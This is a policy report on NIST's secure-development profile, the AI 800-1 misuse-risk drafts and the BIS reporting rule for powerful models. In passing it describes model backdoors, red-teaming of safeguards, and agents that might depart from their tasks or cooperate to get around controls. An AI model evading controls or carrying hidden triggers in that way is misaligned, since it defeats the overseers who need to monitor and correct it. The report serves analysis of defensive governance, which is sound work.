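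A hospital that buys a transcription tool may control none of these practices. It can use the profile's terms to tell suppliers what it needs, and it can sign an agreement that sets out who performs each task and how they will attest to it. Some purchasing rules have since cited the profile. The profile's guidance for buyers is limited, however, because it does not cover deploying or operating an AI system.

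### An example: fine-tuning a downloaded model

Suppose an insurer downloads a language model with public weights and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 50,000 old letters to customers so that it can draft replies to claims. The insurer is now both a system producer and, for the altered model, a model producer.

The insurer would first verify the download by comparing the file's hash or signature with the one the publisher provides, because PW.4.4.R1 covers the model's integrity, origin and security. Under PW.4.4.R2, it would then scan and test the model for vulnerabilities and malicious content before using it. PW.6.1.C1 suggests considering a storage format that makes malicious content harder to hide in the file.

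Under PW.3.1, the insurer would also check the letters for signs of tampering, such as a batch of near-identical letters that all approve large claims. Under PW.3.2, it would record which department the letters came from. It probably cannot find out what data the original developer used to train the model, so it would document that their origin is unknown.

The insurer would then record why it chose this model and how it carried out the whole training process (PS.3.1), along with the origin of the model, its components and its derivatives (PS.3.2). Because a fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, the insurer would also note that the letters contain medical details and decide whether to limit the model to staff who may already read such letters (PS.3.2.R2).

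Finally, the insurer would scan the model for malware and backdoors (PW.7.2.R1) and test it for vulnerabilities (PW.8.2.R1). A backdoor here is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the insurer adds next year's letters, it should test the model again (PW.8.2.R2). It should also decide in advance when to stop using the model or return to an earlier version (RV.2.2.R2).

RV.2.2 has high priority, but going back to an earlier version of a model requires an archived copy, and archiving under PS.3.1 has low priority. The profile also recommends scanning for backdoors but offers no method for finding a well-hidden trigger, and NIST warns that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. NIST was considering adding examples to a later version to show how to carry out the tasks.

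The insurer could complete every step and still have a model that gives customers false information or treats some of them unfairly. NIST acknowledges the profile addresses only cybersecurity risk, and refers readers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile for other risks.

### The framework after the 2023 order

When the order was revoked in January 2025, the profile had been final for six months. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* (2025), a copy of the project page from that month, stated that the profile "supports Executive Order (EO) 14110". In the version updated on 13 April 2026, NIST had removed that sentence but kept the rest of the paragraph and the profile. The profile's introduction still cites the order.

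The base framework, the SSDF, had separate support from Executive Order 14028, President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021. That order had already drawn on NIST's work on software security, and NIST links the SSDF project to it in its list of publications.

In June 2025, President Trump signed a cybersecurity order amending one that Biden had signed on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office (Federal Register, 2025). Trump deleted some of the earlier order's provisions but told NIST to continue work on the SSDF. NIST had to set up an industry consortium by 1 August 2025 to demonstrate the framework in practice, publish a preliminary update by 1 December, and publish a final version within 120 days of that update. Trump also told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include flaws in AI software in their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities. The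 order does not mention SP 800-218A.

NIST published the preliminary update on 17 December 2025, about two weeks late. The draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST summarised the changes in a set of slides. A new practice, PO.6, covers continuous improvement of security processes, and another, PS.4, covers reliable software updates, preferably ones that customers can control. NIST also revised or added examples under several existing tasks.

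NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026. Its project page still listed 1.1 as the final version on 13 April, three days before the order's 120-day period ended, and it is unclear whether NIST has finished the update since. The secure development profile builds on version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific advice for PO.6 or PS.4. The missing PS.4 advice could matter because a model update can change how a customer's whole product behaves.

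### Did the cybersecurity label protect the profile?

There are good reasons to expect a cybersecurity document to survive a change of president. Biden and Trump both ordered work on the same framework. Developers have a commercial interest in preventing the theft of their models, whereas limits on what a model may do for customers can reduce their sales. NIST issued the profile under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, so the profile's legal basis did not depend on the 2023 order.

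But documents without the label survived too. NIST has not withdrawn the Generative AI Profile, which covers bias, disinformation and environmental damage. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides from January, lists the secure development profile among the agency's current work. The slides also list the second version of the AI Safety Institute's misuse-risk draft, from January 2025. The secure development profile still uses the revoked order's language, with "dual-use foundation models" in its title and models that evade human control in its glossary.

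Both companions may have survived because they were final before the revocation, which is as plausible an explanation as their subject. The label seems to have helped more with new work. By January 2026, NIST had a presidential instruction and a new draft for the SSDF, while the misuse-risk draft had not advanced for a year. But the new SSDF work went into the base framework, not SP 800-218A.

NIST's cybersecurity programme has since taken on wider questions about AI. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people that May. "SI", for super intelligence, is the label that US agencies now use for AI. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on AI agents. The secure development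 profile refers readers to an earlier edition of that catalogue.

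## The misuse-risk and red-teaming drafts, July 2024 to January 2025

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) addresses the misuse of working models, which the secure development profile leaves out. NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published a first draft in July 2024 (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2024) and a second in January 2025 (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025). Between the two, the main text grew from 17 pages to 21 and the appendices from two pages to 37. NIST appears never to have issued a final version.

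### What the order asked for and what AISI delivered

The 2023 order set a deadline of 26 July 2024 for red-teaming guidelines, including guidelines on assessing and managing dual-use foundation models. That month AISI had only a first draft, which dealt mainly with assessing and managing models. AISI cited the order's whole red-teaming clause as a basis for both this draft and the January 2025 draft, but only one of the 20 practices in the January draft is about red-teaming a model's safeguards.

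NIST appears never to have published a separate guideline on red-teaming. The Generative AI Profile describes four kinds of red team, and a report on the 2024 red-teaming event remained unpublished. The draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST released in November 2026 could give testers a shared vocabulary, but it does not explain how to run a test. Practice 4.2 of the misuse-risk drafts is therefore the closest NIST came to the guidelines the order described.

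In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, the president also directed AISI to issue guidance on how developers should test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. AISI cited the memorandum in the January 2025 draft, along with the National AI Initiative Act and the 2023 order.

Both drafts cover only deliberate misuse that could harm public safety or national security, such as using a model to help with weapons or hacking, or to produce child sexual abuse material. They leave out accidents, bias and the risks of small specialised models. In July, AISI also listed help with "deception and obfuscation" as an example of misuse, but it removed this in January. Neither draft covers a model that evades human control without a malicious user.

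AISI organised the guidance into seven objectives. Each has several practices, with recommendations for carrying them out and a list of documents that could show whether a developer has done so. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer may replace a practice with another. AISI suggests that the developer then record why the alternative works at least as well.

### Before training: Objectives 1 to 3

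Under Objective 1, before training a model, a developer estimates how it could cause harm. In the January draft, the developer begins with proxy models, models already in use that probably have similar abilities. It collects evidence on how often people have misused them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. It then writes threat profiles, which identify who might misuse the new model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what the harm would be. For example, a company planning a coding model might write one profile for criminals who extort money from hospitals and another for a foreign intelligence service. Both might want help finding software flaws, but they have different aims and resources. Finally, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse.

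The draft recommends documenting the proxy models, a list of threat profiles with reasons for thinking the list is adequate, and a risk assessment for each profile. In January, AISI added a comparison of earlier predictions with what proxy models did in practice, which could show whether a developer's forecasts are regularly too low.

Under Objective 2, the developer plans which safeguards each expected capability would need and how much money, staff and time they would take. It also plans its security, its tests before release and how it will decide whether to release the model. The documents should set out the criteria for choosing safeguards, why the developer considers them adequate, and what it will do if tests show that they are not. In that case, the coding company might offer the model only to verified security firms.

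Objective 3 concerns model theft, which AISI renamed "unauthorized access" in January 2025. Under this objective, a developer assesses who might try to steal the model, including its own employees, and may hire testers to try to break into its systems. It protects the weights in proportion to the risk, for example by requiring two people to approve access. AISI refers developers to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework for part of this work. The developer also writes summaries of the evidence about the risk and of its security measures.

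This objective goes further than the secure development profile in one respect. If a developer relies on keeping a model secret to prevent misuse, AISI recommends developing the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. If the developer learns that the risk has grown, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

### Measuring the risk: Objective 4

AISI separates two questions that people often combine as red-teaming. Practice 4.1 covers what a model can do, and Practice 4.2 covers whether an attacker can get past its safeguards. Strong safeguards can hide a dangerous ability, and a model whose safeguards are weak may have no dangerous abilities.

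Under Practice 4.1, a developer tests the model during and after training, and again inside any product that uses it. The developer starts with cheap automated tests and moves on to more expensive and more precise ones if the results suggest a danger or are unclear. Testers should try to get the best performance from the model by improving the prompts, adding software tools or training it further, since an attacker may do the same. If attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The developer should also keep the test questions out of the training data so that the results don't reflect memorized answers.

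The documentation for this practice should include the tasks, the results, and enough detail for someone else to reproduce each test. It should also include an analysis of how the tasks relate to real misuse, because it is hard to judge harm from a score alone.

Under Practice 4.2, the red-teaming guidance, the developer should give the team a specific goal and a measure of success, and choose people able to reach the goal. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The developer should then compare the team's skill, time and money with those of the attacker in the threat profile. If the team has less, the developer can make its task easier, for example by dividing a complex task into parts or giving the team more access to the model. The team should also try different levels of access, from an ordinary user's account to the model's weights, to find the lowest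 level at which it succeeds.

AISI also recommends reducing legal obstacles, for example by waiving terms of service that would forbid the tests. After the tests, the developer records the team's goal, members, expertise, resources, access and time, and summarizes how far the team succeeded. These details make a failed attack easier to interpret. Two generalists who fail to break a model's safeguards in an afternoon provide much weaker evidence of safety than a specialist team that fails after a month.

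The practice is more specific than the red-teaming advice in the Generative AI Profile, but AISI does not give a minimum team size, a standard set of attacks or a failure rate that should prevent release.

### Release and afterwards: Objectives 5 to 7

Under Objective 5, the developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, collects evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk before choosing how to release the model. Because attackers will keep learning after the tests end, AISI recommends considering a margin of safety, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. The developer records which safeguards it used, what level of access each release gives and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

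Objective 6 covers misuse after release. AISI recommends that developers monitor the ways people access the model, prepare for incidents and provide channels for reporting problems. It also recommends a safe-harbour policy, a promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who test the model in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. A bounty programme can pay these researchers for the flaws they find. The documentation for this objective includes a summary of the monitoring methods, an incident-response process, the disclosure and safe-harbour policies, and the terms of any bounties.

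Under Objective 7, developers should publish regular transparency reports on their tests, safeguards and decisions, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They should share more detailed information with other companies where appropriate and report confirmed misuse to incident databases. They should also document who received the information and how they report incidents.

### Softer wording in the January draft

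NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the January draft, lists five main changes: more on evaluation, new appendices on particular dangers, more emphasis on marginal risk, better advice for open models, and guidance for other companies in the supply chain. A comparison of the two drafts shows other changes that the announcement does not mention.

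| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Define and document a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Choice of red team | Rely on external experts who are "meaningfully independent" | Consider independence as one of several factors |
| A release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
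| A model that no available safeguard can protect | Change the development plan, or do not develop the model | Change the development plan, including by delaying development |
| Detailed information on risk management | Give it to independent recipients who can disclose failings publicly | Share it with other developers and companies, as appropriate |

All five changes leave more to the developer's discretion, but the January draft's table of safeguards still has a row headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk".

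AISI did not explain these changes, but the comments on the July draft suggest a reason. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, warned that lawmakers might turn the voluntary practices into legal requirements. SIIA (2024) pointed to Colorado's AI law, which already drew on NIST guidance. A recommendation to cancel a release would matter much more to companies if a state could make it binding. SIIA also feared that companies would publish less, or release fewer models, if disclosure exposed them to lawsuits.

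### Marginal risk

In the January draft, AISI limited the guidance to marginal risk, the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". A new model adds little risk if it only helps criminals do what they can already do just as easily with a search engine or an older model. The July draft had included a comparison with the other tools available to an attacker, but only in one recommendation. SIIA had asked for a marginal-risk approach, citing a report on open-weight models by NTIA, another Commerce Department agency. NTIA had argued that this approach avoids treating open models more strictly than alternatives with similar risks and benefits.

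AISI's appendix on hacking includes an example of how to calculate marginal risk. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time attackers need for each attack. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so attackers can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 25% of the harm that such attacks already cause.

The coding company could use this method, but the result would depend on the baseline. Suppose the attacks in question cause $500 million of harm a year. If attackers have no other AI tools, the company's model would add 25%, or $125 million. Now suppose attackers already use an older model that saves 12% of the original time, and the $500 million includes its effect. The new model would cut the time for an attack from 88% of the original to 80%. Attackers could attempt 0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.10 times as many attacks,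 so the new model would add 10%, or $50 million.

The company would then adjust this figure down if the extra targets were harder to break into than the existing ones, and up if cheaper attacks attracted more criminals. If it had good evidence that its safeguards would prevent half of the added harm, the remaining marginal risk would be $25 million a year. AISI gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the company would still have to judge whether this was acceptable given the model's benefits, which include helping defenders find and fix flaws.

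For rare disasters, AISI suggests calculating the marginal risk by multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If experts believed a model would raise the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack from 0.5% to 0.7%, the marginal risk would be $40 million a year. The experts' estimates could easily be wrong by a large factor, so developers should treat the result as a rough guide.

If each company compares its new model only with those already available, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk grows. Five successive models that each increased the number of attacks by 10% would together increase it by 61%. AISI recommends updating the estimates as conditions change, but it sets no fixed starting point and no limit on the combined increase. A fixed baseline would overstate a new model's effect by including harm that attackers could cause without it. A developer could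 avoid both errors by reporting the risk relative to the latest models and to those available on a fixed earlier date.

### Open models and the supply chain

Several of the practices are hard to follow for a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights, because it cannot monitor how people use their copies, suspend a malicious user or recall a faulty version. SIIA argued that Objective 5 would be "even harder (if not impossible)" for such developers. It accepted that the July draft let organisations choose their own risk tolerance, but predicted that people would expect them to eliminate any possibility of harm. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for guidance suited to both open and closed models.

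Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, also wanted different treatment for open models, but were more cautious about the most capable ones. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recognised that open models help outside researchers and spread control more widely. They also noted that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can undo a release. They proposed that developers assess open models more thoroughly before release and withhold the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

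AISI made modest changes in January. It added the words "if necessary" to the objective on unauthorised access, since a developer that plans to publish its weights has less reason to keep them secret. It suggested that developers of open models set up ways to learn about misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with altered versions intended for harm. It also removed a separate category of safeguards on whether public access to weights is appropriate, and moved its warning that publishing weights is nearly irreversible to a category on staged release. It suggests in that category that developers consider offering a model through a controlled online service before they publish the weights. It did not adopt the GovAI researchers' proposal on the most capable models.

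The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that supports open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations but did not list them. Much of NIST's advice still fits closed models better than open ones. For example, a hosting site can remove a harmful version of a model from its own pages, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

AISI changed more in its advice for other organisations. In July, it dealt with them in a paragraph or two and concentrated on the original developer. SIIA objected that this put unrealistic expectations on developers, because the risk also depends on who uses a model and how. The January draft has a new section with steps for eight groups:

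- cloud companies and others that provide computing power;
- sites that host models;
- companies that adapt models or build products on them;
- app stores and other distributors;
- independent evaluators and auditors;
- academic researchers;
- government agencies;
- users and the public.

A cloud company, for instance, can help protect the weights, and a hosting site can ban harmful uses in its terms of service. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, praised this section in its comments on the January draft. But the section does not settle who is responsible when several groups could prevent the same harm. If the coding company expects its customers to screen users, and the customers expect the company's safeguards to be enough, users could go unscreened even though each party followed part of the guidance.

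### The appendix on evaluation

Appendix C, new in the January draft, helps developers choose tests and interpret the results. AISI sorts tests by setting, grading method, whether the model works alone or with a person, whether the result is absolute or relative to another model, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. The setting may be a list of questions, a computer system, a conversation with a person, a physical laboratory or a simulation.

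How closely a test resembles real misuse largely determines what a developer can conclude from it. Some dangerous tasks are too risky or unethical to test directly, so developers may use a safe task that needs the same abilities. They may also test one difficult step of the dangerous task, since a model that fails at a necessary step is unlikely to complete the whole. Or they may use a task that is clearly easier than the real one. Failure at the easier task is good evidence that the model cannot do the real one, but success does not show that it can.

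This reasoning supports AISI's advice to begin with cheap tests, but it weakens as models improve. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, AISI warns that leading models often match human experts on the easier tasks, which limits what those tasks can rule out. Developers of the most capable models would therefore often need to run the expensive tests as well.

In its response to the July draft, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended measuring a model's abilities both with and without software tools or access to other systems, because these may let it do much more. AISI had already mentioned tools in July, but in January it gave them far more space, with separate categories for models that answer questions alone and models that can use tools. IAPS also wanted the objectives to follow the stages of a model's life, from planning to the review of incidents.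 AISI kept its seven objectives and added a diagram linking them to those stages. It did not adopt the proposal to split Objective 6 into one objective for collecting information and another for responding to misuse.

### The appendices on hacking and on chemical and biological misuse

AISI identifies three ways a model could increase harm from hacking. It could save attackers time, raise their chance of success, or let people without much skill carry out attacks. The coding company might find that its model does little for an expert but saves a beginner months of study. It would then need to consider both how much the model helps each beginner and how many beginners want to attack anyone.

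Developers can test hacking ability fairly directly by having a model attack isolated computer systems, where it can't harm anyone. A common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. These challenges are smaller than real software and always have a solution, so AISI considers them more useful for comparing models than for predicting real attacks. It also recommends recording the cost of each test, since a model may do better if testers pay for more attempts.

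Safeguards against hacking are difficult to design because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A criminal can pretend to have written some code and ask a model to find flaws in it. AISI therefore suggests giving a very capable model to verified defenders first, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. But it warns that organisations are often slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them, so a head start of a few weeks may protect fewer people than the developer hopes.

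Chemical and biological misuse is harder to test because direct experiments may be dangerous or illegal. AISI recommends uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a safe but comparable task with a model's help than without it. According to the January appendix, these studies need enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. If a model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, for example, a study with ten people in each group would average one success without the model and two with it, and could easily miss the difference. AISI also suggests looking closely at the best performers, because a model might help a few capable people greatly while barely changing the average. NIST returned to uplift studies in a separate draft in November 2026.

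For developers that cannot afford such studies, AISI suggests comparing their model with one that researchers already understand. In its example, researchers find that model A gives people enough help to be a concern, and the developer of model B judges its own risk manageable because B scores much lower on related questions. This is unconvincing, because B could score much lower than A and still be too dangerous to release. The comparison would be more reassuring if model A had proved harmless.

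The appendix also proposes different access controls for different types of capability. Help with reading scientific papers has many good uses and some potential for harm, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. For practical laboratory assistance, developers might also confirm that a user works for a recognised institution. For capabilities with almost no legitimate use, such as help with evading the screening of DNA orders, AISI suggests very tight restrictions.

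Much of this depends on information that developers lack. They know what their models can do, but government agencies know more about which groups might attempt an attack and what has stopped them before. AISI recommends that developers work with these agencies and keep detailed scenarios within a limited group. The public could not then check some of the most important judgements.

### Which models, and how much risk?

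Schuett and colleagues argued that developers might not know whether the guidance applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models matched the order's definition in size and type of training, or about 120 if models built for narrow purposes were excluded. In their view, few if any of these posed a serious risk in 2024. They proposed that AISI list some models that the definition probably includes, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some that it probably excludes, such as those that handle only images. They also proposed more extensive practices for developers of models above the computing threshold.

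AISI kept the order's definition and did not adopt the computing threshold, but it recognised that a developer's size and resources may affect how it carries out the practices. In the chemical and biological appendix, it wrote that detailed threat profiles are mainly necessary for models that may give attackers new abilities, and that comparing other models with existing ones is usually enough. This makes the guidance more proportionate, but a developer must first assess its model to find out which approach applies.

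The disagreement over thresholds was more fundamental. The July draft relied on risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine release decisions. They preferred capability thresholds, such as a particular result in an uplift study, above which a developer may release a model only with adequate safeguards. Developers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk, but risk thresholds are closer to what people care about and could help to set the capability thresholds.

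AISI's Practice 2.1 now links capabilities to safeguards, but it does not recommend what test result should make those safeguards necessary. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) called on AISI to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. This is sensible even if the measurements are poor, because a company that sees the results first may be tempted to choose a limit that its nearly finished product can meet. The EU's code of July 2025 went further on this point.

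Schuett and colleagues also recommended safety cases for the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear energy and aviation companies already prepare them. The January draft contains most of the material for one, including threat profiles, test results and reasons for trusting the safeguards, but AISI did not recommend combining this material into a single argument that an outsider could check.

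SIIA's main technical objection was that the science could not yet support many of the practices. It wanted AISI to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance existed. In July, AISI had already defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome". In January, it changed this to "a target outcome" and added a footnote saying developers might be unable to achieve some objectives fully. It did not label individual practices, so readers cannot easily tell which ones are established and which are aspirational.

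### Experts, privacy and AI agents

In its comments on the January draft, CDT called the text a "marked improvement" but asked for clarifications. It wanted AISI to encourage companies to use independent experts throughout the process, because employees have an interest in the result. It said these experts should include social scientists, since a threat profile depends partly on how criminals behave. CDT also asked AISI to explain the purpose of each recommended document, because a company's engineers and the public need different information and a vague summary may not help either group.

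CDT's third concern was privacy. AISI recommended monitoring for misuse while protecting users, but people often give chatbots very personal information. CDT urged developers to use methods that show staff only anonymous summaries of many conversations. Such summaries can reveal a new pattern of misuse, but a company that wants to stop a particular attacker must eventually identify that person's account, so the summaries could not replace all other monitoring.

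The Center for AI Policy also asked AISI to clarify which documents companies should share beyond their public reports, to encourage policies that protect employees who raise safety concerns from retaliation, and to include security incidents in reporting even when nobody has confirmed misuse.

Several commenters thought AISI had paid too little attention to AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that an agent's written output may look harmless while its actions cause damage, so developers should monitor its effects on other systems. The Center for Data Innovation warned that misuse could spread through networks of agents. In its January appendix on hacking, AISI discussed agents that automate attacks, but it did not add agent-specific advice to the monitoring practices.

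The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) proposed that AISI treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, whereas both drafts define insiders as people who work for or with the developer. It described agents that might depart from their assigned task or even cooperate to get around controls. It also suggested a new practice in which developers would regularly study misuse that their monitoring had missed. The Center for AI Policy requested a separate document on misalignment and loss of control.

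### Status in December 2026

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February and continued to accept comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of government policies, lists the status since that date as "processing consultation" and includes no final text.

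As of December 2026, NIST appears not to have completed, withdrawn or replaced the document. Developers can still use the second draft, but it lacks the standing of a finished NIST publication.

NIST's later work covers some of the same ground. In October 2026, its AI centre, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It includes advice on monitoring agents, checking that the monitors work, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. This is close to what the Institute for Security and Technology had requested, but it does not replace AI 800-1, because the practices concern significant actions that agents take on their own, defined to exclude any action that an operator or an attacker directed.

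NIST's November 2026 report on incident management is closer to Objective 6, because it includes harm from misuse. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers. These plans do not cover the threat profiles, tests and release decisions that make up most of the 2025 draft.

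## The plan to make developers report on powerful models, 2023 to 2025

NIST's guidance was voluntary, but section 4.2 of the 2023 order would have tied part of it to a legal duty. In that section, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their plans, security and red-team results. BIS, Commerce's export-control agency, ran a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but it appears never to have finalized the rule.

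### Who had to report, and what

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or had shown that they intended to, would have to report on an ongoing basis about:

- **Training:** current and planned work on such models, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
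- **Weights:** who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and computer security protected them.
- **Red-teaming:** how the model performed in relevant tests, and what the company did to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to individuals as well as companies, including data-centre owners that trained no models.

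The duty also covered companies that intended to build a model but had not started, so officials could learn about a project before training began. But a developer would have met its obligation by reporting its test results, even alarming ones, and section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a release.

The section also required Commerce to propose rules for US cloud companies under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The companies would have to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could help hackers, and make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities.

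### The missing NIST guidance

The order tied the red-team results to NIST's red-teaming guidelines. Until NIST produced them, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
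- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication or propagation.

This temporary arrangement had two weaknesses. A company that had run no tests on a subject had no results to report. And companies that did test could choose their own methods, which would make it hard for an official to tell from their results which model was more dangerous. For example, one company might report that three biologists had spent a day with its model without getting useful help, and another that its model had answered 60% of the questions in a virology exam.

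NIST had published only drafts of its misuse guidance when the order ended, so the temporary list probably applied throughout. A finished guideline would have made the results easier to compare. But if it had kept the drafts' focus on misuse, it might have left out self-replication, which could happen without a malicious user.

### The computing thresholds

Biden set interim thresholds based on computation because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Commerce was to replace these thresholds with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. In its 2024 proposal, BIS kept most of the numbers but changed the definition of a cluster.

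| Subject | 2023 order | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Same threshold, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, networking above 100 gigabits per second, all in one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, networking above 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

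Biological sequences include the letters of DNA and the amino acids in proteins. The threshold for these models is a thousand times lower, probably because biological models are much smaller than general chatbots and developers would otherwise not have to report them.

For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of training computation is:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

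A token is a word or part of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the calculation should include only the parameters in use.

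Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was 38% of the order's general threshold. To cross the threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. The model exceeds the EU's later threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

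The biological threshold is much easier to reach. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to cross it. But that model would not meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required at least "tens of billions" of parameters.

A cluster at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Real training runs are slower. At 40% of the maximum, the same work would take 29 days, so the cluster threshold covered facilities that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in a common training format.

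BIS's faster networking requirement would have excluded some clusters from the definition, but its removal of the single-site condition could have brought in machines spread over several data centres. BIS also specified that owners should calculate a cluster's maximum speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip calculations involving zeros, and manufacturers may advertise the resulting higher speed.

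In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. There are good reasons to be wary of them. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which the threshold doesn't count. A very large model, on the other hand, may have no dangerous abilities.

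These objections are stronger against a threshold that decides which models a company may release than against one that decides who must answer questions. If the reporting threshold covered a harmless model, its developer would lose some staff time. Missing a dangerous model would be a more serious error, and Commerce could have reduced that risk by updating the threshold.

### The survey of January 2024

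On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported on the new duty on 29 January and said the administration was also looking at legislation.

The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing the companies' answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. This protects trade secrets and details of the companies' security, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the companies answered fully or whether the government learned anything useful.

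### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent rule. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal on 11 September, with a month for comments. The rule applied to US companies and their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. Universities and other non-profit organisations could also be covered.

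Reporting would have worked in two stages. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a developer or cluster owner would email BIS about any activity above the thresholds, including activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

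A developer planning to begin a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in August 2025 would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, at least two months before training began. The developer could then have described its plans and security, but it would have had no red-team results because the model did not yet exist. Those results would have had to come in a later report, and because the rule had no deadline tied to a model's release, BIS might have received them only after the public had the model.

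After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. It could then stop until it had another reportable activity.

BIS would have asked about the order's three subjects, which were training, weights and red-teaming. It added a fourth, which was other information about safety and reliability or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS described all four as requirements of the order, but the order lists only the first three. The fourth would have given officials much more freedom to decide what to ask.

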